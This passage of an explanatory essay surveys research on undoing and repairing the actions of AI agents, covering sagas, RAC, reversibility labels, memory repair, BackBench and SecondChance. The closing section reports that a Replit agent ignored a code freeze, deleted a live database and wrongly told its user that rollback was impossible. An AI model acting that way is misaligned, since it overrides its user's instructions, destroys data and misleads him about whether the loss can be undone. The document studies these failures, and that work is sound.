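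A compensating transaction undoes the effect of a step but need not restore the exact earlier state. Suppose a flight has 40 free seats. A saga books one, leaving 39, and then another customer books one, leaving 38. If the saga fails, its compensation should add one seat back, making 39. If it restored the original 40, the airline would sell a seat twice.

The blog post *Fault Tolerance and Data Consistency Using Distributed Sagas* uses a common example, booking a trip. The airline, the hotel and the car hire firm each run their own system, so no single transaction can cover all three. Suppose an agent books a trip for Priya, and the airline keeps £30 of any fare it refunds.

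| Order | Action | Result | Priya has paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Book the flight | Succeeds | £250 |
| 2 | Book the hotel | Succeeds | £550 |
| 3 | Book the car | Fails, as there are none left | £550 |
| 4 | Cancel the hotel | Refund of £300 | £250 |
| 5 | Cancel the flight | Refund of £220 | £30 |

The agent cancels in reverse order because a later booking may depend on an earlier one. For example, if the hotel gave Priya a discount for flying with that airline, it may ask for her flight reference when it processes the refund, so the flight booking should still exist then.

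The £30 is residue that no compensating step can recover. The agent could have reduced the risk by booking in a better order. If the car is unavailable for one trip in five, booking it last loses £6 per trip on average. If the agent books the car first and the flight last, it never has to cancel a flight because another booking failed.

Each step of a saga takes effect immediately, so other people can rely on a booking before the saga has finished. If Priya's colleague sees her flight in a shared calendar and buys the seat next to hers, cancelling her booking does not cancel his.

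### A log that the agent does not have to manage

A programmer can write compensations in advance only if the steps are known in advance. An agent built on a language model chooses its next step after seeing the result of the last one, so nobody can list every path it might take. A developer could simply tell the agent to clean up after itself, but then the clean-up depends on the same reasoning that may have just gone wrong. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, moved the job out of the agent and into the software around it. Their system, RAC, works as follows:

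1. When the agent calls a tool, RAC enters the call in a permanent log as pending. It later adds the result and marks the call as completed or failed.
2. If a call fails for a reason that looks temporary, RAC tries it again, waiting between attempts.
3. If the retries fail, RAC asks a language model for another tool that could do the same job, and tries that.
4. If the alternatives fail too, RAC goes back through the completed calls, latest first, and runs the compensation for each. It takes the details it needs, such as a confirmation number, from the log.
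5. RAC tells the agent what failed and what it has undone, and the agent continues from there.

Perera and colleagues give the example of changing a reservation. One agent finds the customer's account, another changes the flight and the hotel, and a third charges a fee for the change. If the hotel refuses the change, RAC restores the original flight. The third agent finds no net change and does not charge the fee.

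RAC needs pairs that match a tool with the one that compensates for it. A developer can declare these pairs when setting up the agent. A tool's author can also declare its partner in the tool's description under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard through which agents discover tools. For example, the author of "book flight" can list "cancel flight" as its partner for every agent that uses the tool. If nobody has declared a pair, RAC uses a language model to infer one.

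Because the log includes finished calls, RAC could have withdrawn the clearance that Alice's manager had already given. But if RAC finds no compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this so that RAC wouldn't stop whenever an agent printed a line of text, which can't be undone. As a result, RAC also treats an email to a customer as having no side effects, though nobody can unsend it. RAC also rolls back everything in the log, even steps that would still be useful. If Priya would happily take the train from the airport, cancelling her flight and hotel because she has no car is a poor decision.

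If a compensation fails, RAC logs the error and sends it to the user. The published pseudocode seems to end the rollback there, which would leave any earlier bookings in place until a person dealt with them.

### What the benchmarks found

Perera and colleagues compared RAC with a plain agent, the same agent with instructions on how to recover from failures, and SagaLLM, a system that plans a whole job in advance and attaches a compensation to every step. Most runs used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was rather old by late 2026.

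The simplest tests came from τ²-bench, a set of customer service tasks. On the airline tasks, RAC and SagaLLM both succeeded 97 per cent of the time and the plain agent 82 per cent. On the retail tasks, RAC succeeded every time, SagaLLM 98 per cent of the time and the plain agent 90 per cent. An agent can also succeed on this benchmark by handing the customer to a human without leaving a mess. An agent that refuses to act has nothing to undo, but it doesn't fix the customer's problem either. On the telecoms tasks, SagaLLM succeeded every time but completed only 2 per cent of the tasks, while RAC succeeded on 99 per cent and completed them all.

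On five harder planning tasks from another set, REALM-Bench, almost every system succeeded on almost every run, so the main difference was in how many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) they used. SagaLLM used between 52,000 and 250,000 per task, and RAC between 9,000 and 33,000. On one of these tasks, SagaLLM performed 137 compensations, while the plain agent needed none. Perera and colleagues think the likely cause is replanning, which faults in SagaLLM's original plan or unexpected disruptions could trigger. However, they report RAC's results on that same task inconsistently, giving three successes in three runs in one place and one in three in another.

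The instructions mentioned every failure in the benchmarks, so the team wrote three new tasks. In one, machines break down temporarily and the agent only has to try again. The other two are impossible. In one of these, the machines never recover. In the other, the agent has to book flights for three people, but the third booking always fails. To succeed at an impossible task, the agent has to give up with none of its changes left in place. The table gives the number of successes in three runs, with Gemini 2.5 Flash before the comma and OpenAI's more capable GPT-5.4 after it.

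| Task | Plain agent | Agent told how to recover | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines fail temporarily | 0, 0 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| Machines fail permanently | 0, 3 | 0, 3 | 2, 0 | 3, 3 |
| Third booking always fails | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 2, 0 |

RAC did best overall, but its worst results were on the group booking, the most direct test of a saga. It only had to cancel two flights. It did so twice with the weaker model and never with the stronger one, which Perera and colleagues attribute to hallucination. With the weaker model it also recorded 15 compensations on this task. Perhaps when the agent regained control after each rollback, it booked the same flights again and hit the same failure.

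With its limits removed, SagaLLM went through ten rounds of planning on the task with permanently broken machines, made about 34,000 unnecessary compensations and used five million tokens before it gave up.

These results are suggestive at best. A system that works half the time has a one in eight chance of succeeding in all three runs. The comparison with SagaLLM is also weak, because Perera and colleagues could not get its published code to run, got no answer from its authors, and tested a version they had repaired themselves. They claim that RAC is at least 1.5 to 8 times better on speed and tokens for complex problems, but on the telecoms tasks RAC was slower than SagaLLM and used more tokens, though it did far more of the work.

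In the earlier trench example, digging was worthwhile only if refilling worked about two times in three. A developer who lets an agent take risky steps because RAC can undo them is likewise relying on the undo to work often enough, and two clean exits in six group bookings give little reason to expect that.

### Declaring in advance what can be undone

RAC looks for a way to recover after something has failed. It would be better to know before the agent acts whether recovery is possible. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) propose labelling every tool with one of five classes, R0 to R4. Their paper is an unreviewed preprint, and they acknowledge that most of its evidence is limited. They labelled 536 tools from 20 MCP servers. The last two columns of the table show how many tools fell into each class and what they suggest an agent may do with them.

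| Class | Meaning | Tools | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Changes nothing outside the agent | 333 (62%) | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | The exact earlier state can come back | 31 (6%) | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable state at a known, limited cost | 18 (3%) | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 (7%) | Ask every time |
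| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall or compensate for the effect | 115 (21%) | Never act alone |

Priya's flight would be R2 if she had agreed to risk the £30. An email to a customer is R4, even if the agent can delete its own copy. Waghmare and Sufi assume the worst about a tool that the system does not recognise and label it R4 too, whereas RAC treats it as having nothing to undo. RAC could use their labels to distinguish a harmless print command from an email.

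An agent can restore an earlier state exactly only if someone recorded that state in full, the agent already has the authority to write it back without anyone's help, and no outsider has seen the changed state or acted on it. Suppose an agent changes the price of a sofa on a public website from £500 to £50. The old price is on record and the agent can restore it in a second, but exact restoration becomes impossible as soon as a customer sees the new price. If she orders the sofa, correcting the price doesn't settle what the shop owes her.

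Of the 203 tools that change anything, 115 are R4 and only 31 are R1. These are draft labels written with the help of AI. Sufi, a coauthor of the paper, reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148, setting two aside for lack of evidence. Only 75 of his ratings matched the draft, while 67 were higher and six were lower. His review was hardly an independent check, because he rated nine tools in discussion and approved AI suggestions in batches for the other 139.

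The disagreement is most striking for R1, the class of tools that are supposed to be easiest to undo. The sample included all 31 tools that the draft labels put in R1, but Sufi put only two of the sampled tools there. Part of the difference came from what counts as an effect. If editing a shared document sends an automatic notification, the draft labels classify the edit by whether the document can be restored, while a stricter reviewer may count the notification, which nobody can take back. The reviewer's assumptions about who could carry out the recovery also differed from the draft's.

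Agents can also ask for permission too often. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded agent runs to see where a gate based on their classes would have paused for approval. Of 770 harmless runs in which the agent had originally succeeded, only 119 would have gone through without a pause. People who have to approve something in most tasks may stop reading what they approve, in which case the label protects them less than it seems to.

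### How an undo can erase later work

An agent can meet the requirement of a full record by saving a copy of a file before editing it. But restoring the whole copy can also erase later changes. Suppose an agent rewrites the first paragraph of a report on Monday. On Tuesday, Omar adds a week's figures to the third paragraph. On Wednesday, his manager finds that the rewrite was wrong and tells the agent to undo it. If the agent restores the copy it saved on Monday, it removes Omar's figures along with its own mistake.

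Waghmare and Sufi tested this case on four small text files, using three ways of undoing the edit. The results were the same for all four files.

| After the agent's edit | Put back the saved copy | Put it back only if nobody has edited since | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Restores the file | Restores the file | Restores the file |
| A colleague edits another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Stops and leaves the file alone | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the colleague's |
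| A colleague edits the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Stops and leaves the file alone | Stops and leaves the file alone |

A three-way merge compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file to identify the agent's changes and remove only those. When the agent and the colleague have changed the same line, no program can safely choose the right text, so the merge leaves the decision to a person.

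The same problem arose in Git, a program that records successive versions of a project as "commits". The usual command for undoing a commit removes the latest one from the history, which worked when nobody had committed anything since the agent. When a colleague had added a commit, the command removed that one and left the agent's mistaken commit in place, although the colleague's file was still on the disk. A check that the latest commit was still the agent's prevented this by stopping the undo.

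Git also produced an exception to one of the R1 labels. If the agent commits during a merge, undoing the commit restores the files but not the markers Git uses to track the unfinished merge. The tests covered two such cases, and both lost the markers.

In SQLite, a small database program, an agent created a table and then removed it. This normally restored the database, except that one kind of table left behind an empty internal table, a residue that most owners would probably accept. But when a colleague added a row to the new table before the agent removed it, the row was destroyed too. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent started, so a test that only compared those two states would have counted this as a perfect restoration.

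So declaring a compensation for each tool isn't enough. "Remove table" is the obvious way to reverse "create table", and RAC might well run it. RAC undoes the agent's steps in reverse order, which keeps them from interfering with one another but doesn't protect Omar's work, which isn't in the agent's log. An undo is safer if it reverses only the agent's own change, as with adding one seat back, and if it first checks whether anyone has built on that change. For a single value, the agent can have SQLite restore the old value only if the current one is still what the agent wrote. In the tests, this left a colleague's later change to the same row untouched.

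In all these tests, Waghmare and Sufi's own test programs did the saving, merging and checking, while the classifier only applied the labels. They made the edits one after another, so the tests don't show what happens if Omar is typing while the agent restores the file. They also closed browser tabs containing unsaved drafts. Reopening the tab brought back plain text in Chrome's open-source version and Firefox but not in Safari, so whether an employee can reverse closing a tab can depend on the browser.

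### When the agent acted on a false memory

The methods described so far choose what to undo by when it happened, either starting with the last step or reversing everything since a given time. This works poorly when new information undermines a justification, because the mistake may affect one early decision and leave most of what followed sound. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes choosing instead by which actions depended on the mistake.

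They work with agents that keep memories between conversations. A memory can be false because someone planted it, because it is out of date, because it belongs to another user, or because the agent distorted it while summarising. Suppose a travel assistant has stored the note "Dana's conference is in Lyon", which is really about a different Dana. It plans a train journey to Lyon, finds a hotel there, and saves a new note that Dana likes hotels near the old town. It also recommends travel insurance, because of the conference and because Dana said she wanted some. Once somebody has identified the first note as false, the method takes the following steps:

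1. It builds a map of what depended on what, using records that the agent kept while working. The train and the hotel depend on the Lyon note. A currency conversion that the agent happened to do afterwards does not.
2. It follows the map from the false note and marks everything that may rest on it: the train, the hotel, the insurance and the note about the old town.
3. It removes the mark from anything that also has support from elsewhere. Dana's earlier request, which the agent had stored as a separate note, supports the insurance.
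4. It deletes the false note and puts any unsupported notes derived from it where the agent can no longer use them.
5. It redoes the steps that affect the final answer and keeps the rest.

This is much like annulment, in which the man acquitted of an abolished offence still could not teach because of his conviction for theft. But the check for other support is lenient, because one sound source is enough to keep a step even if it supports only part of that step. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a plan sets a destination and a budget, and a sound source for the destination is enough to keep the whole plan, including a budget that came from the false memory.

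In tests with OpenAI's GPT-4o on 150 made-up cases in shopping, travel and customer support, the method produced a correct answer 85.3 per cent of the time. The best alternative, in which a language model judged what to repair, reached 77.3 per cent and needed more calls to the model. Deleting all of the agent's memories, including the true ones, gave a correct answer in only 40.7 per cent of cases.

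When the researchers asked the final question again using the repaired memories, 26.6 per cent of the corrected cases went wrong again, compared with 12.1 per cent for the language-model judge. Combining the two figures changes the ranking.

| Method | Correct at first | Still correct when asked again | Average calls to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency-guided repair | 128 of 150 | 94 of 150 | 5.7 |
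| Language-model judge | 116 of 150 | 102 of 150 | 9.8 |
| Dependency-guided repair, redoing nearly every step | 126 of 150 | 117 of 150 | 24.0 |

The selective method's corrections last less often than the judge's, and the thorough version's last most often, at four times the cost. Most of the relapses involved out-of-date memories, 78.1 per cent of which caused the same error again. The selective method might be reasonable for an agent that only has to answer one question, but the thorough version's extra calls seem well worth making if the false memory concerns someone's allergy.

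The method also cleaned up less than its description suggests. Of the 143 notes in the cases that might have derived from a false memory, the check found other support for 141, and the method disabled none of them. On another 50 cases adapted from a different benchmark, the method gave the right answer 68 per cent of the time, against 54 per cent for the next best method, and few of those repairs failed later.

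More fundamentally, the method repairs only the agent's own records. It can correct the note about Lyon but cannot get a refund for a train ticket the agent has already bought. Wang and colleagues say that redoing a step with outside effects requires a tool that can be reset or compensated. It would make sense to use their map to choose which bookings to cancel and a system like RAC to cancel them. Dana would then lose the train and keep the insurance. Wang and colleagues did not test anything like this, and they assume that something else has already found the false memory, which may be the hardest part in practice.

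### How rare these mechanisms are

Most research on agents with lasting memories is about storing and retrieving information. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works and found 269 on retrieving stored information and 200 on writing it, compared with 66 on forgetting and 27 (about 6 per cent) on rollback. They deliberately searched for work on topics like rollback, so the low figure is unlikely to be due to where they looked, though they describe their counts as estimates, not a census.

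Even the figure of 27 makes the field look better than it is, because it includes systems that revert a stored fact or compensate for a half-finished job, as well as those that undo something in the outside world, such as a payment. Ding and colleagues think the last kind is the rarest, and it matters most to anyone harmed by an agent. None of the works in their survey reported how often recovery succeeded after the agent's stored information had become faulty, or what resources it required.

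Rollback can also do new damage. Suppose an agent pays a supplier, crashes, and restarts from a copy of its state saved before the payment, so it has no record of having paid. It may then word its second request slightly differently, so the bank treats it as a new payment and pays the supplier again. Ding and colleagues describe a remedy from other work, which is to record irreversible effects outside the saved state and, on restarting, reuse the recorded result instead of repeating the action.

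*ROLLBACK THE WORLD, KEEP THE REFLECTION* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different kind of forgetting. An agent that returns to an earlier state with its memory wiped is likely to repeat its mistake. The paper's system restores the agent's surroundings but keeps the lessons of the failed attempt. For example, an agent returned to a point before it picked up a key still remembers that a door was locked, but no longer believes it is holding the key. Across three benchmarks, this raised the average success rate by up to 6.57 percentage points.

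### Actions that succeed and lose their justification

These systems differ in what triggers them. A saga responds to a failed step. RAC responds to errors, calls that take too long, and problems a developer has told it to look for. Wang and colleagues start from a wrong answer and a memory that someone has identified as false. Yu and colleagues' system reviews the agent's progress at intervals or at the agent's request, and goes back if the current attempt looks unlikely to complete the task. Reversibility Classes have no such trigger because they apply before the agent acts.

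Suppose a hospital manager tells an agent to postpone 30 patients' appointments by a month to make room for a visiting surgeon's clinic. The agent moves them all, every message arrives, and no tool returns an error. The delay is a harmful means, because some of the patients are in pain and will wait longer so that the surgeon can treat others. Its justification could then fail in any of the usual ways. The surgeon might cancel, or it might turn out that she had her own room and never needed the slots. Or the manager might come to think that he should not have made people in pain wait without asking them.

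In all of these cases, the log shows the same 30 completed calls. It records what the agent did and how to reverse it, but not why anyone thought the actions were acceptable. A developer could add the reason to the log along with something to check, such as whether the surgeon is still coming. That would catch the cancelled clinic and perhaps the unnecessary one. A check for the manager's change of mind would be much harder to write, because nothing in the calendar changes when he realises that he treated people badly. Each system takes the goal as given and measures whether the agent achieved it, and by that standard the agent did well.

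Software can carry out a reversal whatever the reason for it. If the manager decides that the delay was wrong, he could ask a system like RAC to run the compensations, and it would move the appointments back just as it would after a crash. But deciding whether to reverse a successful action is different from deciding what to do after a crash. Half a trip is usually worth little, so when a step fails it is reasonable to cancel the rest by default. A successful action has produced something that people may rely on. By the time the manager changes his mind, the surgeon's new patients may have booked time off work, and some of the original 30 may prefer their new dates. RAC can only roll back the whole log, so it would move everybody back, which would wrong a second group of people in order to put things right with the first.

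Timing is also a problem for him. A failed booking returns an error within seconds, when the hotel will still refund the room. People can take years to change their minds about what is right, as Parliament did about the laws against gay sex, and by then the saved copies and the refund period will have expired. Waghmare and Sufi let developers record how long each tool's effects can be undone and how long to keep a saved state. Anyone choosing those periods should allow time for second thoughts as well as for errors, at least where the action harms someone.

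It isn't obvious that an agent should make this decision by itself. An agent that reversed finished work whenever it came to disapprove of it would be unpredictable and could be mistaken. The corrigible agents that Potham and Harms describe would report their doubts to the manager and wait. He would then need to know who was affected, what could still be undone and what undoing it would take, which a good log could supply. He would also need to know what kind of repair the patients would want. BackBench has begun to collect people's preferences about repair, but none of the systems here takes them into account.

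## BackBench, a test of how computer-using agents repair harm

In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between ways of repairing harm an agent had caused. They trained a small model on these choices and used it to guide an agent that operates a desktop computer. They also built BackBench, a set of 50 tasks that each begin just after an agent has caused harm.

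They call the problem harm recovery, which means getting from a harmful state to a safe one by the path that people judge best. In their example, an agent installs a routine update from a vendor's official server, not knowing that attackers control it. The update recruits the computer into a network that attacks other machines. The agent could disable the computer's network connection and kill the malicious program. It could restore the last trusted backup. Or it could wipe the disk, reinstall everything, change all the passwords and check the rest of the network. Somebody could call the result safe in each case, so the agent needs a way to choose. Li and colleagues write its objective as

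choose *π* to maximize E[*R*(*τ*)], subject to *s_T* ∈ *S_safe*

Here *π* is the agent's policy, the rule it uses to pick its next action. Following the policy produces a path *τ*, a sequence of states and actions that starts in the harmful state and ends in the state *s_T*. *R*(*τ*) is a score for how well the path matches what people value in a repair, and E is the average over the different paths the policy can produce. *S_safe* is the set of states in which the agent has repaired the harm as far as possible.

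Unlike the impact penalties, this objective has no baseline, so the agent may leave the computer in a new condition if people would prefer that. The states include only the condition of the computer, not what somebody has learned from a leaked file. The words "as far as possible" also mean that a computer can count as safe even if its files are permanently lost.

### Fast and narrow repairs

To find out what people value in a repair, Li and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 write 775 scenarios in which an agent had done harm, and several plans for dealing with each. Twenty people with programming skills compared two plans in each of two scenarios and explained their choices. The researchers drew eight qualities of a good repair from these 40 explanations. Then 230 people scored pairs of plans from 1 to 5 on each quality and said which plan they would want, giving 1,130 judgments.

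A logistic regression then estimated how much each quality affected the choice. A coefficient of 0.258 for speed means that one extra point multiplies a plan's odds of being chosen by about 1.29. The table's last column converts each coefficient into the chance that a plan is chosen over another that scores one point lower on that quality and the same on the others.

| Quality | What a high score means | Coefficient | Chance of winning |
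|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | The agent can finish the plan quickly | 0.258 | 56% |
| Focus | The plan targets the core problem without overreach | 0.249 | 56% |
| Side harms | The plan avoids causing new harm | 0.089 | 52% |
| Communication | The people affected learn what happened | 0.086 | 52% |
| Autonomy | The plan respects users' choices | 0.054 | 51% |
| Likelihood of success | The plan will probably work | −0.023 | 49% |
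| Long-term resolution | The harm will not recur | −0.082 | 48% |
| Comprehensiveness | The plan addresses every part of the harm | −0.319 | 42% |

Only speed, focus and comprehensiveness had effects that chance does not easily explain. People's preference for *less* comprehensive plans is surprising, but the regression compares plans with equal scores for everything else. A plan that covers more ground without being more likely to work or to prevent a recurrence may just look complicated. The lack of a clear effect for likelihood of success is also a reason for caution, because hardly anyone wants a repair that fails. The eight scores probably overlapped too much for the regression to separate their effects well.

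The weights also varied with the setting. Communication and autonomy mattered more in scenarios about mental health support, and speed mattered more when an agent was routing city traffic.

Two people independently rated 130 of the pairs, and their agreement was low. Li and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.15, a measure that allows for agreement by luck:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

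A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If each person picks each plan half the time, two people will agree by chance on 50 per cent of the pairs. A kappa of 0.15 then means they agreed on 57.5 per cent.

Li and colleagues take this as evidence that people have different values about repair. That is plausible, but they had also told GPT-4.1 to write scenarios with no single clear best solution, which makes disagreement likely. Careless rating would also lower kappa. Asking the same people to judge the same pairs again a few weeks later would help distinguish these explanations, since values should be more stable than lapses of attention.

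If the disagreement is genuine, it limits what any shared standard can achieve. With 57.5 per cent agreement, on average at most about 69 per cent of people support the more popular plan in a pair. Even a perfect predictor of the majority's choice would therefore pick the wrong plan for about three people in ten.

### A spreadsheet in the wrong channel

BackBench runs on OSWorld, a framework in which agents operate a virtual Linux desktop. Its tasks cover five kinds of harm:

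- *Availability*: people lose access to a system or resource.
- *Financial*: somebody loses money.
- *Integrity*: data is lost, corrupted or manipulated.
- *Deliberate misuse*: someone exploits a system to cause harm.
- *Security*: a system is under threat or sensitive data is exposed.

Each kind has four to six starting situations, and every situation appears twice, once with a limit of 15 steps and once with a limit of 50. A step is a single action, such as a click or a command. The agent is told its limit, so it can choose a shorter repair when it has fewer steps.

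In one task, an agent has posted a link to a spreadsheet of sensitive employee information in a company's general Slack channel instead of the accounting team's private channel, as it intended. In the recovery that Li and colleagues describe, the agent deletes the message and checks in both Slack and Google Sheets that only the accounting team still has access. It then posts the report in the right channel and explains the mistake.

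The check in Google Sheets matters because deleting a message does not cancel a link that somebody has already copied. But suppose the spreadsheet lists salaries, and Tom opened it before the agent deleted the message. He now knows what his colleague Aisha earns, and the agent cannot undo that. The formula counts this state as safe because every setting on the computer is correct, but Aisha may still be harmed, especially if nobody tells her what happened.

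### Ten plans and a choice

Li and colleagues tested a method that generates several plans and selects one:

1. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads a description of the harm and the current state of the desktop, and writes ten recovery plans.
2. A selector picks a plan. In one version, GPT-4.1 compares the plans two at a time using a written rubric of the eight qualities, and the plan with the most wins goes forward. In the other, a small model trained on the human judgments gives each plan a score, and the highest score wins.
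3. Sonnet 4.5 carries out the chosen plan, but may depart from it if something unexpected happens.

They compared both versions with Sonnet 4.5 working without this method. Thirty people each watched ten pairs of videos showing two agents dealing with the same harm, and said which had done better. The researchers turned these choices into ratings like those of chess players. The version with the trained selector finished 120 points above the plain model, and the version with the written rubric finished 75 points above it. If one system is *D* points ahead of another, its expected share of wins is

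1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

A gap of 120 means the version with the trained selector should win about 67 per cent of comparisons, compared with 50 per cent for a gap of 0. Li and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 judge written summaries of the same runs.

| Comparison | Rating gap | Expected wins, human raters | Expected wins, GPT-4.1 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained selector against plain model | 120 | 67% | 67% |
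| Written rubric against plain model | 75 | 61% | 75% |
| Trained selector against written rubric | 45 | 56% | 40% |

Both kinds of judge ranked the plain model last. They disagreed about which selector is better, but the difference between the selectors is within the margin of error for both. GPT-4.1 had chosen the plans in the rubric version, so it may have favoured its own choices.

The experiment cannot show that human preferences caused the whole improvement, because the plain model had no prepared plan, while the other agents were given the best of ten plans. Any plan might have helped, particularly with a limit of 15 steps, where the gains were largest. A fairer comparison would include an agent that follows a plan picked at random from the ten.

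### What the ratings leave out

An agent's share of wins doesn't measure how much harm it removed. An agent that removes 5 per cent of the damage every time could win every comparison with one that removes none, while two excellent agents compared against each other would each win about half. The formula requires the agent to end in a safe state, but the human evaluation doesn't test this separately. Li and colleagues say that their plain agents did poorly, but they don't report how often any of the systems removed the harm.

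The video raters also had instructions to choose the faster agent if both had achieved the same result. This is a sensible tie-breaker, but it means that a win for a fast agent is not independent evidence that people care about speed.

Li and colleagues also assume that something else has already detected the harm, so that they can study recovery by itself. In BackBench the agent begins with a description of what has gone wrong. In actual use, an agent would usually have to notice for itself that it had posted to the wrong Slack channel, because Slack shows a message as sent whichever channel it goes to.

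Finally, none of the raters had suffered the harm they were judging. The first 20 were told to imagine that it had happened to them, and the 230 were asked which plan they would want if they "were in this situation". In the spreadsheet case, a rater could take that to mean being Aisha, her employer or the person in charge of the agent. The video raters simply judged which agent had done better.

### Preferred repair and complete repair

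The repair people prefer can differ from a complete repair, which removes as much of the harm as possible and makes up for the rest. Both can differ from restoration. Restoring the Slack workspace exactly would mean only deleting the misplaced message, which would leave Aisha uninformed. A complete repair would include telling her, even though that adds a new message.

Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, use a much stricter test of restoration. They take a run in which an agent completed a task and replay its actions several times to make sure they always succeed. They then stop partway through, let the desktop drift into an erroneous state, and have an agent try to return it to the stopping point. The recovery counts if the screen matches the one at that point and the remaining actions from the original run still complete the task.

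This catches off-screen changes, such as an altered settings file, that someone watching a BackBench video could easily miss. It can still overlook damage unrelated to the task. If the agent deleted a holiday photo while formatting a slide, the remaining actions would work just as well.

Bang and colleagues found that agents, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, rarely tried to go back when left to continue on their own. Explicitly telling them to go back raised the success rate by about 18 percentage points on average, but even the best fell short of complete recovery. When people judged whether a recovered state matched the intended one, they agreed 82 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.45. The two studies used different materials, but it makes sense that people agree more readily about whether something has been restored than about which of two repairs is better.

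### Whether a quick repair is enough for the victims

Speed is clearly valuable while harm is spreading. One of the first 20 raters chose a plan because it stopped upsetting content from reaching more people, and called the alternative "good for later". Another, whose scenario involved millions of dollars, preferred a plan that started arranging restitution over one that only stopped the harm in progress. Both choices seem reasonable, and in many real cases an agent could stop the harm first and then repair it. It could delete the message now and spend the next day finding out who had opened the spreadsheet. BackBench makes the agent fit everything into one short run, so it has to choose between the two instead of deciding which to do first.

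Once the harm has stopped spreading, the case for a quick and narrow repair is much weaker. What the company owes Aisha depends on what happened to her, as the dock owners' claim did after the storm, and the preferences of strangers in a survey cannot reduce it. But Aisha can give up part of what she is owed if she would rather have a short apology than a long investigation. Her employer cannot do that for her, and may want a quick repair mainly because it attracts less attention.

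The formula can accommodate this distinction. A designer could put the duties to victims into the definition of a safe state, for example by requiring that nobody without permission still has access and that everyone whose salary was exposed has been told. People's preferences would then rank only the paths that meet these requirements. The agent would sometimes be unable to meet them within 15 steps, in which case it should contain the harm and give a person a list of the remaining tasks.

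### Tests with newer models

In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) come closer to this arrangement. They collected 129 errors that agents made during simulated customer service and other office and personal tasks, and had 12 models continue from the moment after each error. They scored correcting the error separately from completing the recovery. For a complete recovery, the model also had to finish the task without damaging anything the tests protected. Where there was a simulated user, it had to tell the user about the error, meet the user's goal, follow the service's rules and make no false claims.

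Under each of four conditions, the models tried to repair every error they faced. The table gives the share of runs that corrected the error, then the share that completed the recovery.

| Help given | GPT-6.1-sol, the best model | All 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21%, 16% | 2%, 2% |
| A notice that an earlier action was wrong | 21%, 15% | 2%, 2% |
| The location of the error | 27%, 16% | 2%, 2% |
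| A description of the error and a repair plan | 43%, 27% | 11%, 5% |

These rates include 15 errors that nobody could have corrected and 57 for which the researchers knew of no fix. Even where they had demonstrated one, the best model completed only 54 per cent of recoveries with a plan, in the two environments where it ran. Most models performed about the same when told that they had a mistake to fix, or where it was. BackBench gives its agents a description of the harm from the start, so its results are little evidence of how they would do without one.

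The separate scores also show failures that a single verdict could hide. On tasks in simulated personal apps, 84 runs passed the task's own test, but 40 of them left the original error in place, in some cases a duplicate payment. Without a plan, GPT-6.1-sol told the user about the error in 74 per cent of its customer service runs, while no other model did so in more than 6 per cent. With a plan, the smaller model gpt-oss-20b admitted the error in 61 per cent of its runs but corrected it in none.

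Noticing an error is difficult on a desktop too. In *CUA-Recovery* (2026), six agents took over jobs that already contained mistakes. They recognized the mistakes at most 44 per cent of the time, and even with three attempts they completed at most 25.5 per cent of the jobs. Some failures like these may come from poor general ability rather than a specific weakness at repair. *UndoBench* (2026) tries to separate the two by running the same job with and without a fault, a control that BackBench lacks.

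Dokme and colleagues also examined 30 runs one state at a time to see how long the errors stayed fixable. Fourteen errors could still be fixed at the end of the run, so a slow agent would have lost time but not the chance to repair them. In nine others, the researchers could identify exactly when a fix became impossible, and it was always at the mistaken action itself, so even an instant repair would have come too late.

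## The Replit database deletion and other accidents with deployed agents

Researchers who test agents on planted errors usually know whether a fix exists, but someone who loses data to an agent in ordinary use has to find out, and the easiest way is to ask the agent. When an agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database in July 2025, it gave him the wrong answer about whether the data could be recovered.

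### A deletion during a freeze

Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people starting software businesses. He was building a web app on Replit, a service where an AI agent writes and runs the code, and posting about the experiment as he went. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), he had told the agent not to change any code without his permission. He had also declared a code freeze, a halt on all changes until further notice, and he complained that the agent kept ignoring his freezes.

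On 18 July Lemkin posted that the agent had deleted the live database late the previous day, though several reports date the deletion to the 18th. The database held business contacts, and Particle.news' *Replit CEO Apologizes and Rolls Out Guardrails After AI Deleted Production Database* puts the loss at records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. The agent told him he could not roll the database back because it had destroyed every version. He tried anyway. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," he wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduces. He had the data back by 19 July.

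Reports disagree about who recovered the deleted database. Fortune (2025) credits Lemkin, while a reposted article, *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, credits Replit. Lemkin probably ran Replit's own rollback tool, as Vanlightly describes in a blog post on cleaning up after AI systems. In any case, he did not need anyone's permission to restore the database.

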